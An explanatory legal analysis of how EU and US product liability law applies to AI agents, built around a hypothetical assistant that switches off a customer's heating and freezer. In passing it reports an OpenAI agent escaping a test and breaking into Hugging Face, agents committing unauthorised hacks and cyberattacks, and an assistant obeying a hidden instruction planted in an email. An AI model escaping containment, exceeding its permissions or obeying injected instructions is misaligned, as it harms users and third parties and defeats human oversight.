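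The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May.

### Which software, and who pays

Under the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

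The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book, for example. How this applies to text written by a language model is unsettled. If an AI office assistant wrongly tells a customer that he can safely leave the heating off in January, the seller of the assistant could argue that the customer relied on information. That argument is much weaker if the assistant turns the heating off itself, because the software's own action then caused the damage.

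If the defect is in a model the seller bought from another company, the injured person can sue the seller, the model's developer or both. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards her.

The old directive still governs products that reached the market before the changeover. These could include OpenAI's dots, which have just arrived in Europe. But an update that substantially modifies a product counts as putting it on the market again. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A new underlying model could meet both conditions, so an agent may soon come under the new directive.

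### How far the member states have got

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, published on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft as of 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

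In a country that misses the deadline for transposing the directive, an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. That country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the injured person may still be worse off than a claimant in Germany.

Member states may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it, but some differences will remain. Germany will let manufacturers argue that science could not yet have revealed a defect, except for products of genetic engineering, while Finland will not allow this argument. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to use the directive's rules that help them prove their case, and that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

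### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, not what the claimant personally expected.

The Directive's test for defectiveness concerns safety, not fitness for use. An assistant that writes poor emails is not defective in this sense, even if it is useless. But an assistant that handles 99.9% of requests correctly may be defective if its errors on the rest cause fires. The test is easier to apply to an open-ended agent than a duty of accuracy, because a court can ask whether the agent behaved dangerously without first defining its task. Some American courts also ask what consumers expect, while others compare the product with a safer design.

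A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances. Article 7 lists nine, one of which is the product's presentation, including its instructions and technical features. A seller that advertises help with "any task" therefore raises expectations about many tasks. Warnings are also part of the presentation, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

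Reasonably foreseeable use covers the use the manufacturer describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, as when a machine operator loses concentration. The closest equivalent for an AI agent may be a user who approves a list of ten actions after reading only the first two.

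A court must also consider how the product's ability to learn or acquire new features affects it. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Product liability law therefore largely avoids the AI Act's question of whether unintended means count as an error. If the assistant notes that a family likes cool bedrooms and lowers the heating a little each night until the pipes freeze, the court need not decide whether anything malfunctioned.

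Another circumstance is the foreseeable effect of other products. Suppose a thermostat reports 40 degrees Fahrenheit, about 4 degrees Celsius. An assistant that treats the figure as Celsius will turn the heating off, because 40 degrees Celsius would be dangerously hot. A seller that lets customers connect many brands of thermostat can foresee this kind of error.

Finally, the court considers relevant safety requirements, which could include the AI Act's accuracy and robustness duty. But that duty will rarely apply to household uses, and if it applies only because of an agent's use in recruitment, it has little relevance to a claim over a thawed freezer.

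### Boston Scientific: defective without proof of a fault

In 2005, a manufacturer that now belongs to Boston Scientific told doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could gradually degrade, which could drain the battery and stop the device without warning. It recommended that doctors consider replacing those pacemakers. In some of its defibrillators, a magnetic switch could stick and prevent a life-saving shock, so the company recommended turning the switch off. Hunton & Williams' law firm note *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015) reports that German patients had their devices replaced and their health insurers claimed the costs from the company. Nobody had found a fault in the particular devices that surgeons removed.

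The EU Court of Justice considered potentially defective pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (C-503/13, 2015). *Don't skip a beat* (Sanchez Graells) quotes the main steps of its reasoning. Patients who depend on these devices are particularly vulnerable, so they can expect a particularly high level of safety, and a failure has an "abnormal potential for damage". If devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may therefore treat every device in that group or series as defective, without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty.

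The manufacturer also had to pay for surgery to replace the pacemakers. For the defibrillators, the German court had to decide whether turning off the switch would have been enough.

The new directive keeps this rule in recital 30. A court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that justify such high expectations.

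### Whether a known failure rate makes every copy defective

If tests show that the office assistant wrongly switches off an appliance once in every 1,000 household commands, one could argue under *Boston Scientific* that every copy is defective.

In one respect the argument is stronger for software than for pacemakers, because all copies of an assistant that run the same model with the same tools have the same tendency to fail. Some of the pacemakers would have worked perfectly for years, but nobody knew which. For the assistant, the failure rate is the chance that any copy will go wrong on a given command, not the share of defective copies. If that rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, a household that gives ten commands a day, or 3,650 a year, has a 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 97%, chance of at least one wrong shutdown in a year.

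Extending the rule would also spare claimants the nearly impossible task of reconstructing why a model chose a particular command. The seller, by contrast, can run the same command thousands of times and count the failures.

Critics already thought the judgment went too far. Hunton & Williams ask whether courts should treat a whole line of home thermostats as defective if they had a 1% chance of measuring the temperature wrongly. The formal ruling, quoted in In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*, mentions pacemakers and defibrillators only as examples, so its wording does not rule this out. Lucas Bergkamp, a lawyer at the same firm, suggests in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (2015) that the test itself may be flawed.

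However, the court's reasons are narrower than its wording. They rest on the patients' vulnerability and an abnormal risk, whereas most mistakes by an AI office assistant, such as a duplicate calendar entry, endanger nobody. Every model also has some failure rate, so if any known rate were enough to make a product defective, every agent would be defective, though the public is not entitled to expect perfection. Such a rule could also discourage testing, since a company that measured its failures would be collecting evidence for claimants.

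It is also unclear what would count as the "series". The same model might cause frequent shutdowns in one assistant and almost none in another that asks for confirmation first. A failure rate therefore describes one version of the whole assistant, including its tools and settings, and may not apply after the next update.

Extending *Boston Scientific* to AI agents seems justified where a person's health depends on what the agent controls and the failure rate is well above what the public would accept. An agent that controls the heating in a frail person's home in winter could qualify. If the agent controls a freezer full of food, the court should treat the failure rate as important evidence but still weigh it against the other circumstances. A claimant may not need *Boston Scientific*, because she can argue that a dangerous tendency in every copy is a design defect.

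The practical stakes are also lower than for the pacemakers, where patients needed surgery before anything had failed. A seller can usually fix an assistant with an update, and the directive does not compensate customers for the defective product itself. The rule would therefore matter mainly for proving the defect after an accident.

### Help with evidence and proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The manufacturer of an agent holds most of the evidence, so the directive helps the claimant prove them.

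Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. In a case about an agent, she might ask for the log of its commands, its failure rates in tests, and reports of similar accidents. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which may mean compiling new documents.

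Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer does not disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that aims to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes the causal link too.

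A further presumption is aimed at complex technology. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the directive does not put a percentage on "likely". The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, for example by using its logs to show that the customer switched off the heating himself.

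### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11, this defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and these are within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control while it can still supply updates, which for a cloud-based agent probably means as long as the service exists. If the manufacturer installs a new model in March and the agent starts misreading thermostats, the manufacturer is responsible for the new defect.

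A manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary update may be liable for the resulting damage, although the directive does not itself oblige anyone to issue updates. If the manufacturer supplies the update and the customer carelessly fails to install it, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

The state-of-the-art defence is more promising for makers of agents. The manufacturer must prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was sold or while the manufacturer controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance.

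Whether the defence succeeds will depend on how specifically the court describes the defect. The seller would describe it narrowly, as a shutdown caused by one combination of instruction, stored note and appliance that nobody could have predicted. The claimant would say that the assistant takes drastic action on vague instructions, a known weakness that developers can test for. Her description seems closer to the purpose of the directive. If the narrow description were enough, almost every failure of an open-ended agent would count as undiscoverable, and recital 32's rule on unexpected behaviour would have little effect. A recital cannot override an article, though, so the manufacturer must still have a chance to prove that even the general weakness was unknown.

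If an assistant is less secure than the public is entitled to expect and this leads to damage, the seller is liable for the full amount, even if a hacker contributed to the damage. This could happen, for example, if an email contained a hidden instruction to switch off the heating and the assistant obeyed it.

### Losses that count, and losses that do not

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for work. Only individuals can claim. If the office assistant deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer can claim any cost of recovering them. If it deletes his employer's accounts, neither he nor the employer can claim under the directive.

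Many mistakes by office agents cause only financial loss, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or a ticket that nobody can use. The directive covers such losses only if they result from injury, property damage or lost data. It does not cover breaches of privacy or discrimination, so an applicant whom the assistant wrongly rejects has no claim under it. On 13 October, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

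Other claims remain open. A customer can sue the seller for breach of contract, but the directive's ban on excluding liability does not cover contract claims, so the customer may have to rely on consumer law to challenge a clause limiting the seller's liability. Someone without a contract can bring a fault-based claim under national law, but must prove carelessness without the directive's presumptions, and some countries, including Germany, restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. The GDPR and discrimination law provide compensation for breaches of their own rules, which would help the rejected applicant more than the owner of a useless ticket.

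The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. At most, a breach of it could help them show fault under national law.

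### The freezer and the heating

A customer connects the office assistant to his freezer and heating system through the manufacturers' apps. Before a week away in January, he asks it to keep his energy bill as low as possible. The assistant switches both off. Food worth €300 spoils, and a pipe freezes and bursts. The water ruins his floor and leaks into the flat below.

If the seller's advertisements show a family using the assistant to manage its home, the public can expect the assistant to keep a house above freezing, or at least to ask before it turns everything off. The seller's best reply is that the assistant did what the customer asked. The customer's request also makes it harder to presume a defect from an obvious malfunction, since a switched-off freezer, unlike an exploding bottle, is sometimes what the owner wanted. The malfunction would be obvious if the customer had asked the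 assistant to turn off only the hall light.

The reply is still not very convincing. People use agents to avoid spelling out every step, so vague instructions are part of an agent's foreseeable use. A minimum temperature or a request for confirmation would have prevented the damage at little cost.

The food, the pipe and the floor are property, so the customer can claim for them. Under the old rules, a €500 deduction for property damage would have left him with nothing if he had lost only the food. He could also claim for damage to the freezer, because he, not the freezer's manufacturer, connected the assistant to it. If the assistant had instead heated the empty house to 28 degrees all week, his only loss would have been a large heating bill, which the directive does not cover.

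Causation should be fairly easy to prove, because the log records the commands and pipes typically burst in unheated houses during a frost. The seller could rebut the claim for the food by showing that a power cut had already thawed the freezer. The state-of-the-art defence looks weak, since any developer can test how an assistant responds to a request to save energy. If the heating app sent the customer low-temperature warnings for two days and he ignored them, the court could reduce his compensation.

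The freezer's manufacturer is probably not liable for what the assistant did, because it does not take responsibility for another company's software merely by allowing a connection. Its position would be different if it had presented the assistant as part of the freezer.

The seller's terms might forbid customers to connect the assistant to heating or kitchen appliances. Such a clause cannot exclude liability to an injured person. Because it also describes the product, it may lower the level of safety that people can expect, but how far depends on what the assistant lets customers do. If its menu still offers heating apps, some customers will predictably connect them. Even if the menu omits them, an assistant that can operate any website can log in to the heating company's site.

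The seller is much less likely to be liable if the assistant refuses to control heating and the customer gets around this by writing his own connection, because that behaviour is hard to call readily predictable. If the assistant clearly warned him but let him continue, a court might find the assistant defective but reduce his compensation because he ignored the warning. Consistent documents can keep an assistant outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but under the Product Liability Directive the seller may have to build the restriction into the product.

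The neighbour downstairs is in a stronger position than the customer. She never saw the terms, connected nothing and gave no instructions. She must still prove that the assistant was defective, but the customer's carelessness does not reduce what the seller owes her. Under Article 13, only her own fault, or that of somebody for whom she is responsible, can reduce it. The seller would have to pay her in full and could then try to recover part of the money from the customer under national law.

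## Design defects in American law, from chatbots to driving software

If the pipe had burst in California, the customer and his neighbour would have sued under state law. In *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court wanted the cost of injuries to fall on manufacturers rather than on people powerless to protect themselves. It also wanted to give manufacturers a reason to design safer products. Claims about AI mostly allege design defects, because every copy of an assistant runs the same software.

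American courts have two main tests for a design defect. The consumer-expectations test, which resembles the EU's, compares the product with what its users expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits, usually by comparing the design with a safer alternative. States differ on which test applies and who has to prove what.

### When users have no clear expectation

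Ray Barker was seriously injured while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising outriggers, a seat belt and a roll bar. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and Barker lost. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court reversed, holding that a manufacturer must also allow for reasonably foreseeable uses.

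The court held that a design is defective if it fails either test. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and the cost and drawbacks of that design. Like the EU's test, neither test requires the product to have a single fixed task.

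*Soule v General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer-expectations test. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car, and a front wheel broke loose and crushed the floor against her ankles. She blamed a weak weld and the design of the frame. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but do not know how a frame should behave when another car hits it at a particular angle and speed. It held that in such a technical case the jury should hear experts and weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Soule kept her $1.65 million award only because the trial court's mistake in instructing the jury on consumer expectations had probably not affected the verdict.

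Some of the office assistant's errors would resemble the exploding car. If a customer asks for music and the assistant turns on the oven, the jury needs no expert. The frozen pipes are a harder case because the customer asked for the lowest possible energy bill, and people may disagree about how literally an agent should take this. His expectation that the pipes would not freeze probably would not be enough, since Soule presumably expected her ankles to survive a collision and the court still wanted evidence about the frame. California courts will probably treat many claims about agents the same way, at least until people have enough everyday experience of agents to know what to expect from them.

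In *Aubin v Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court preferred the consumer-expectations test and refused to make claimants prove that a safer design existed.

### The cost of asking first

The best-known version of the risk-utility test is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but are not required to. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

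Suppose the assistant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $5,000 in property damage each time it operates a household appliance. The expected damage is $5,000 ÷ 10,000, or $0.50 per task. The seller could add a confirmation step that takes the customer ten seconds, which costs $0.10 if the customer's time is worth $36 an hour. If the step prevents 80% of the damage, it saves $0.40, which is $0.30 more than it costs, so its absence looks like a defect.

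The result depends on which tasks the confirmation step interrupts. If 5 of every 100 tasks involve an appliance and the assistant asks for confirmation on all 100, the customer also has to approve 95 harmless emails and calendar entries. The seller could instead use a filter to decide when to ask. In the table, an imperfect filter catches 90% of appliance tasks and wrongly interrupts 5% of the others.

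| Design, per 100 tasks | Cost of confirmations | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Asks every time | $10.00 | $0.50 | $10.50 |
| Asks when an imperfect filter flags a task | $0.93 | $0.70 | $1.63 |
| Asks before every appliance task and no others | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Asking for confirmation before every task costs four times as much as never asking. Each confirmation costs $0.10 and an appliance confirmation saves $0.40, so asking every time would pay for itself only if at least a quarter of all tasks involved appliances. A product that only controls appliances would easily meet that condition, but a general-purpose agent probably would not. The seller can therefore cite its product's broad range of tasks as a good answer to a claimant who proposes constant confirmation, but not to one who proposes asking only before appliance tasks.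 That narrower design seems feasible, because the software that runs the agent can detect when the model requests the heating tool. It is harder to implement if the agent controls the heating through an ordinary website, where the dangerous click looks much like any other.

The 80% estimate could also be wrong, because customers who see too many requests may approve them without reading. The step is not worthwhile if it prevents less than 20% of the damage. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out injuries. If each appliance task also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a death, and the jury valued a life at $10 million, the expected harm would rise by $10 per appliance task, and even asking every time would be worth the delay.

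A jury does not have to do this arithmetic, but one side must supply the evidence for it. Under section 2(b), the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The burden of proof matters greatly for an agent because the seller knows how often customers use each tool, how often they reject a proposed action and how long confirmations take.

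### Garcia v Character Technologies

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have often treated software as a service. The most detailed ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product came from a case about Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and other roles. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services.

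The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In her *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), issued on 21 May, she noted that Florida's rule on strict liability does not define "product". The Restatement it is based on gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts do not usually treat ideas, words or images as products, and have rejected claims that a video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* books were defective because of what they expressed.

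However, a Florida trial court had allowed a product liability claim by someone who was hit by a Lyft driver and said the driver's app was distracting. The claim concerned how the app worked, not the ideas in it. Conway drew the same distinction, holding that the chatbot app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia objected to what the chatbots said about sex and suicide, but also to design choices. She complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

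She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the other claims continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

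The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a chatbot, because almost everything it does consists of words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a lawyer could say the same of nearly any harmful answer. The distinction is easier to apply to an agent that turns off the heating, because the command to the thermostat expresses no idea to anyone and the missing confirmation step is plainly a design choice. So under Conway's approach, an agent is easier to treat as a product when it acts than when it gives advice.

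### Raine v OpenAI and the related suits

The coordinated suits against OpenAI may lead to the first trial on these questions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

The law firm Anderson Kill summarises the alleged defects as mechanisms that reinforced harmful conversations and a lack of effective safeguards. The parents argue that ChatGPT fails the consumer-expectations test because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal. The plaintiffs in the other coordinated suits also object to what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic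 design", its tendency to agree with and flatter users, as National Law Review reports. They say OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequately testing how this design would affect vulnerable people.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the parents' allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This allegation would be especially useful under the risk-utility test because, if it is true, the parents could offer OpenAI's own technology as the alternative design. The comparison is imperfect because wrongly refusing to reproduce a song barely inconveniences a user, whereas abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress might harm them. The jury would therefore have to consider what the block should do.

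OpenAI denies liability, arguing that ChatGPT is a service. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, the company also attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of ChatGPT. That argument will depend on what OpenAI should have foreseen. Its terms prohibited users from seeking help with self-harm, but a company can expect some users to be suicidal when millions of people use its chatbot to discuss anything they like.

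The rulings up to early December 2026 have not decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design is defective:

- In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It found that they raised common questions of law and fact, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.
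- On 13 April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v OpenAI*. The case concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, while a separate state case concerns his killing of his mother. Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. According to Courthouse News, he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.
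- On the same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that his former girlfriend feared he would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her.

By 1 December, the San Francisco group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases, and the product question was still central, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

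Even if courts accept that AI systems are products, claimants must prove injury and causation. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites *De Leon v DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed claims that a gambling app's design had caused addiction, because New York law requires a physical injury. An AI office assistant that books the wrong flight would similarly lead to few design-defect claims, because such mistakes rarely cause physical injury.

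Newer suits mention agents but mostly rely on other laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over allegedly false claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints also cite agents that committed computer crimes against their users' intentions, and that Iowa's includes a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that their agents carried out cyberattacks without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The groups want an injunction under California's unfair competition law, so they do not need to show that an agent is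 a defective product.

### Benavides v Tesla

A jury has already decided a design-defect case about software that acts in the physical world. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

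Tesla's manual told drivers to pay attention at all times and to use Autopilot's steering feature on highways with controlled access, and this road was not one. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The claimants replied that Tesla knew drivers ignored these limits and could have built them into the car, by using maps to stop Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads and by monitoring drivers' attention more closely. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The claimants also said Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

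In August 2025, the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective car and failed to warn adequately. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict binds no other court, and juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear which alleged defect persuaded this one. But the case shows that a written limit on a product's use does not necessarily defeat a design claim when the manufacturer can foresee that users will ignore the limit and could enforce it in software. As under the EU directive, banning heating systems in the office assistant's terms might give the seller little protection if users could still connect them from its menu.

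Enforcing limits is harder for a general-purpose agent than for a car. Driving software can use a map to tell a highway from a side street, but whether a request to an agent is safe may depend on what is in the freezer or who is at home. A seller that advertises "any task" may also have set no limits to enforce. The claimant would then argue that the assistant lacked a safeguard, rather than that it let customers exceed its limits. The absence of limits doesn't help the seller, because its advertisement invites the uses it would need to call unforeseeable.

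### Would negligence fit better?

The design-defect test in section 2(b) of the Restatement comes close to negligence. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. For the confirmation step, this gives the same comparison of $0.10 with $0.40. California's test is stricter, because *Barker* lets the jury use hindsight to decide whether a design had "excessive preventable danger".

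One reason to prefer negligence for frontier AI is that it applies whether an agent is a product or a service. It also covers conduct before anything goes on sale. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face a defective product, but a court could still ask whether a careful company would have isolated the test properly. Bryan Choi, a law professor, adds in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems instead of treating safety as a property of the technology alone.

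Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey examined existing law in a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation. They concluded that developers who neglect leading safety practices, such as rigorous adversarial testing and strong safeguards against misuse, may substantially increase their risk of liability. They also found considerable uncertainty about when a developer is liable for what a third party does with its model, and expected the answer to vary by state. They said that publishing good safety procedures can itself raise the legal standard, because courts can compare a developer's practices with those of others in the industry. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* is due to appear in 2026.

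Ryan Abbott makes a different argument for negligence in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). He would judge a system's conduct by a negligence standard once its manufacturer shows that it is safer than a reasonable person doing the same job, so that strict liability doesn't discourage automation that prevents accidents. This works best for driving, where the accident rates of people and software can be compared. Nobody has a similar baseline for an assistant that answers email, buys tickets and runs the heating.

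Catherine Sharkey favours product liability. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she argued that it can cope with systems that keep learning and changing. Her model is American law on medical products, which combines regulation with lawsuits so that regulators can adjust their rules when lawsuits reveal dangers they missed. Gardhouse and colleagues list *Untangling AI Liability*, her forthcoming article with Kenneth Abraham, among recent work on liability for agents. Abraham has gone further on highly automated cars. In 2019, he and Robert Rabin proposed that manufacturers should eventually pay for the injuries these cars cause, without anyone having to find a defect.

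Trent Kannegieter's *Nondeterministic Torts* (2026), in the *Yale Law Journal*, is named for a property of language models that complicates both kinds of claim. A model usually picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different actions. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 tasks, a claimant who repeats her request 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure again (1 − 0.9999^1000), and she would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

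A claimant might even argue that this randomness amounts to a manufacturing defect, though the argument is probably wrong. If a bottle bursts because of a hidden crack, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was, because the bottle departed from its intended design. A claimant could compare one disastrous action in 10,000 to the cracked bottle. But the model worked as its developer built it, and the developer chose to let it act on uncertain outputs without a check. If courts accepted the comparison, sellers would be liable for every harmful departure from the behaviour they intended, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

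In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that developing and releasing the most dangerous advanced AI systems should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. He also favours punitive damages when an accident could easily have been far worse, since no court could make a company pay after a catastrophe. Courts may resist calling AI abnormally dangerous because they usually reserve that category for uncommon activities, and using frontier models is now common, although training them is not.

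Neither theory fits every failure of an agent. Design defect suits the freezer well, because the claimant can name a missing feature and estimate its cost. It is less suited to a tendency that comes from training, such as the recklessness Anthropic found in its models, because nobody may know which change in training would have removed it. In a negligence case, a court can still consider whether the company looked for the tendency and what it did after finding it. But the claimant still needs specifics. Mark Walters lost his libel suit over ChatGPT partly because he could not show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

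### What Congress might change

The AI LEAD Act, a September 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products to settle the dispute over whether they are products or services. People could sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not waive their liability by contract, and states could still adopt stronger protections. The household customer would no longer face the argument in *Garcia* over whether software counts as a product, but a jury would still have to decide whether the assistant should have asked before turning off the freezer.

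The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This rule is aimed more directly at agents. Hugging Face could rely on it without proving a design defect, and perhaps the neighbour whose flat flooded could too. The customer might not count as a third party, and because he asked the assistant to save energy, its action may be hard to call unintended. Like most of the draft's provisions, the rule might not apply until 18 months after enactment.

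Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that other senators from both parties called in the autumn of 2026 for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. By contrast, the RISE Act, a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish specified information about how those systems work and where they fail.

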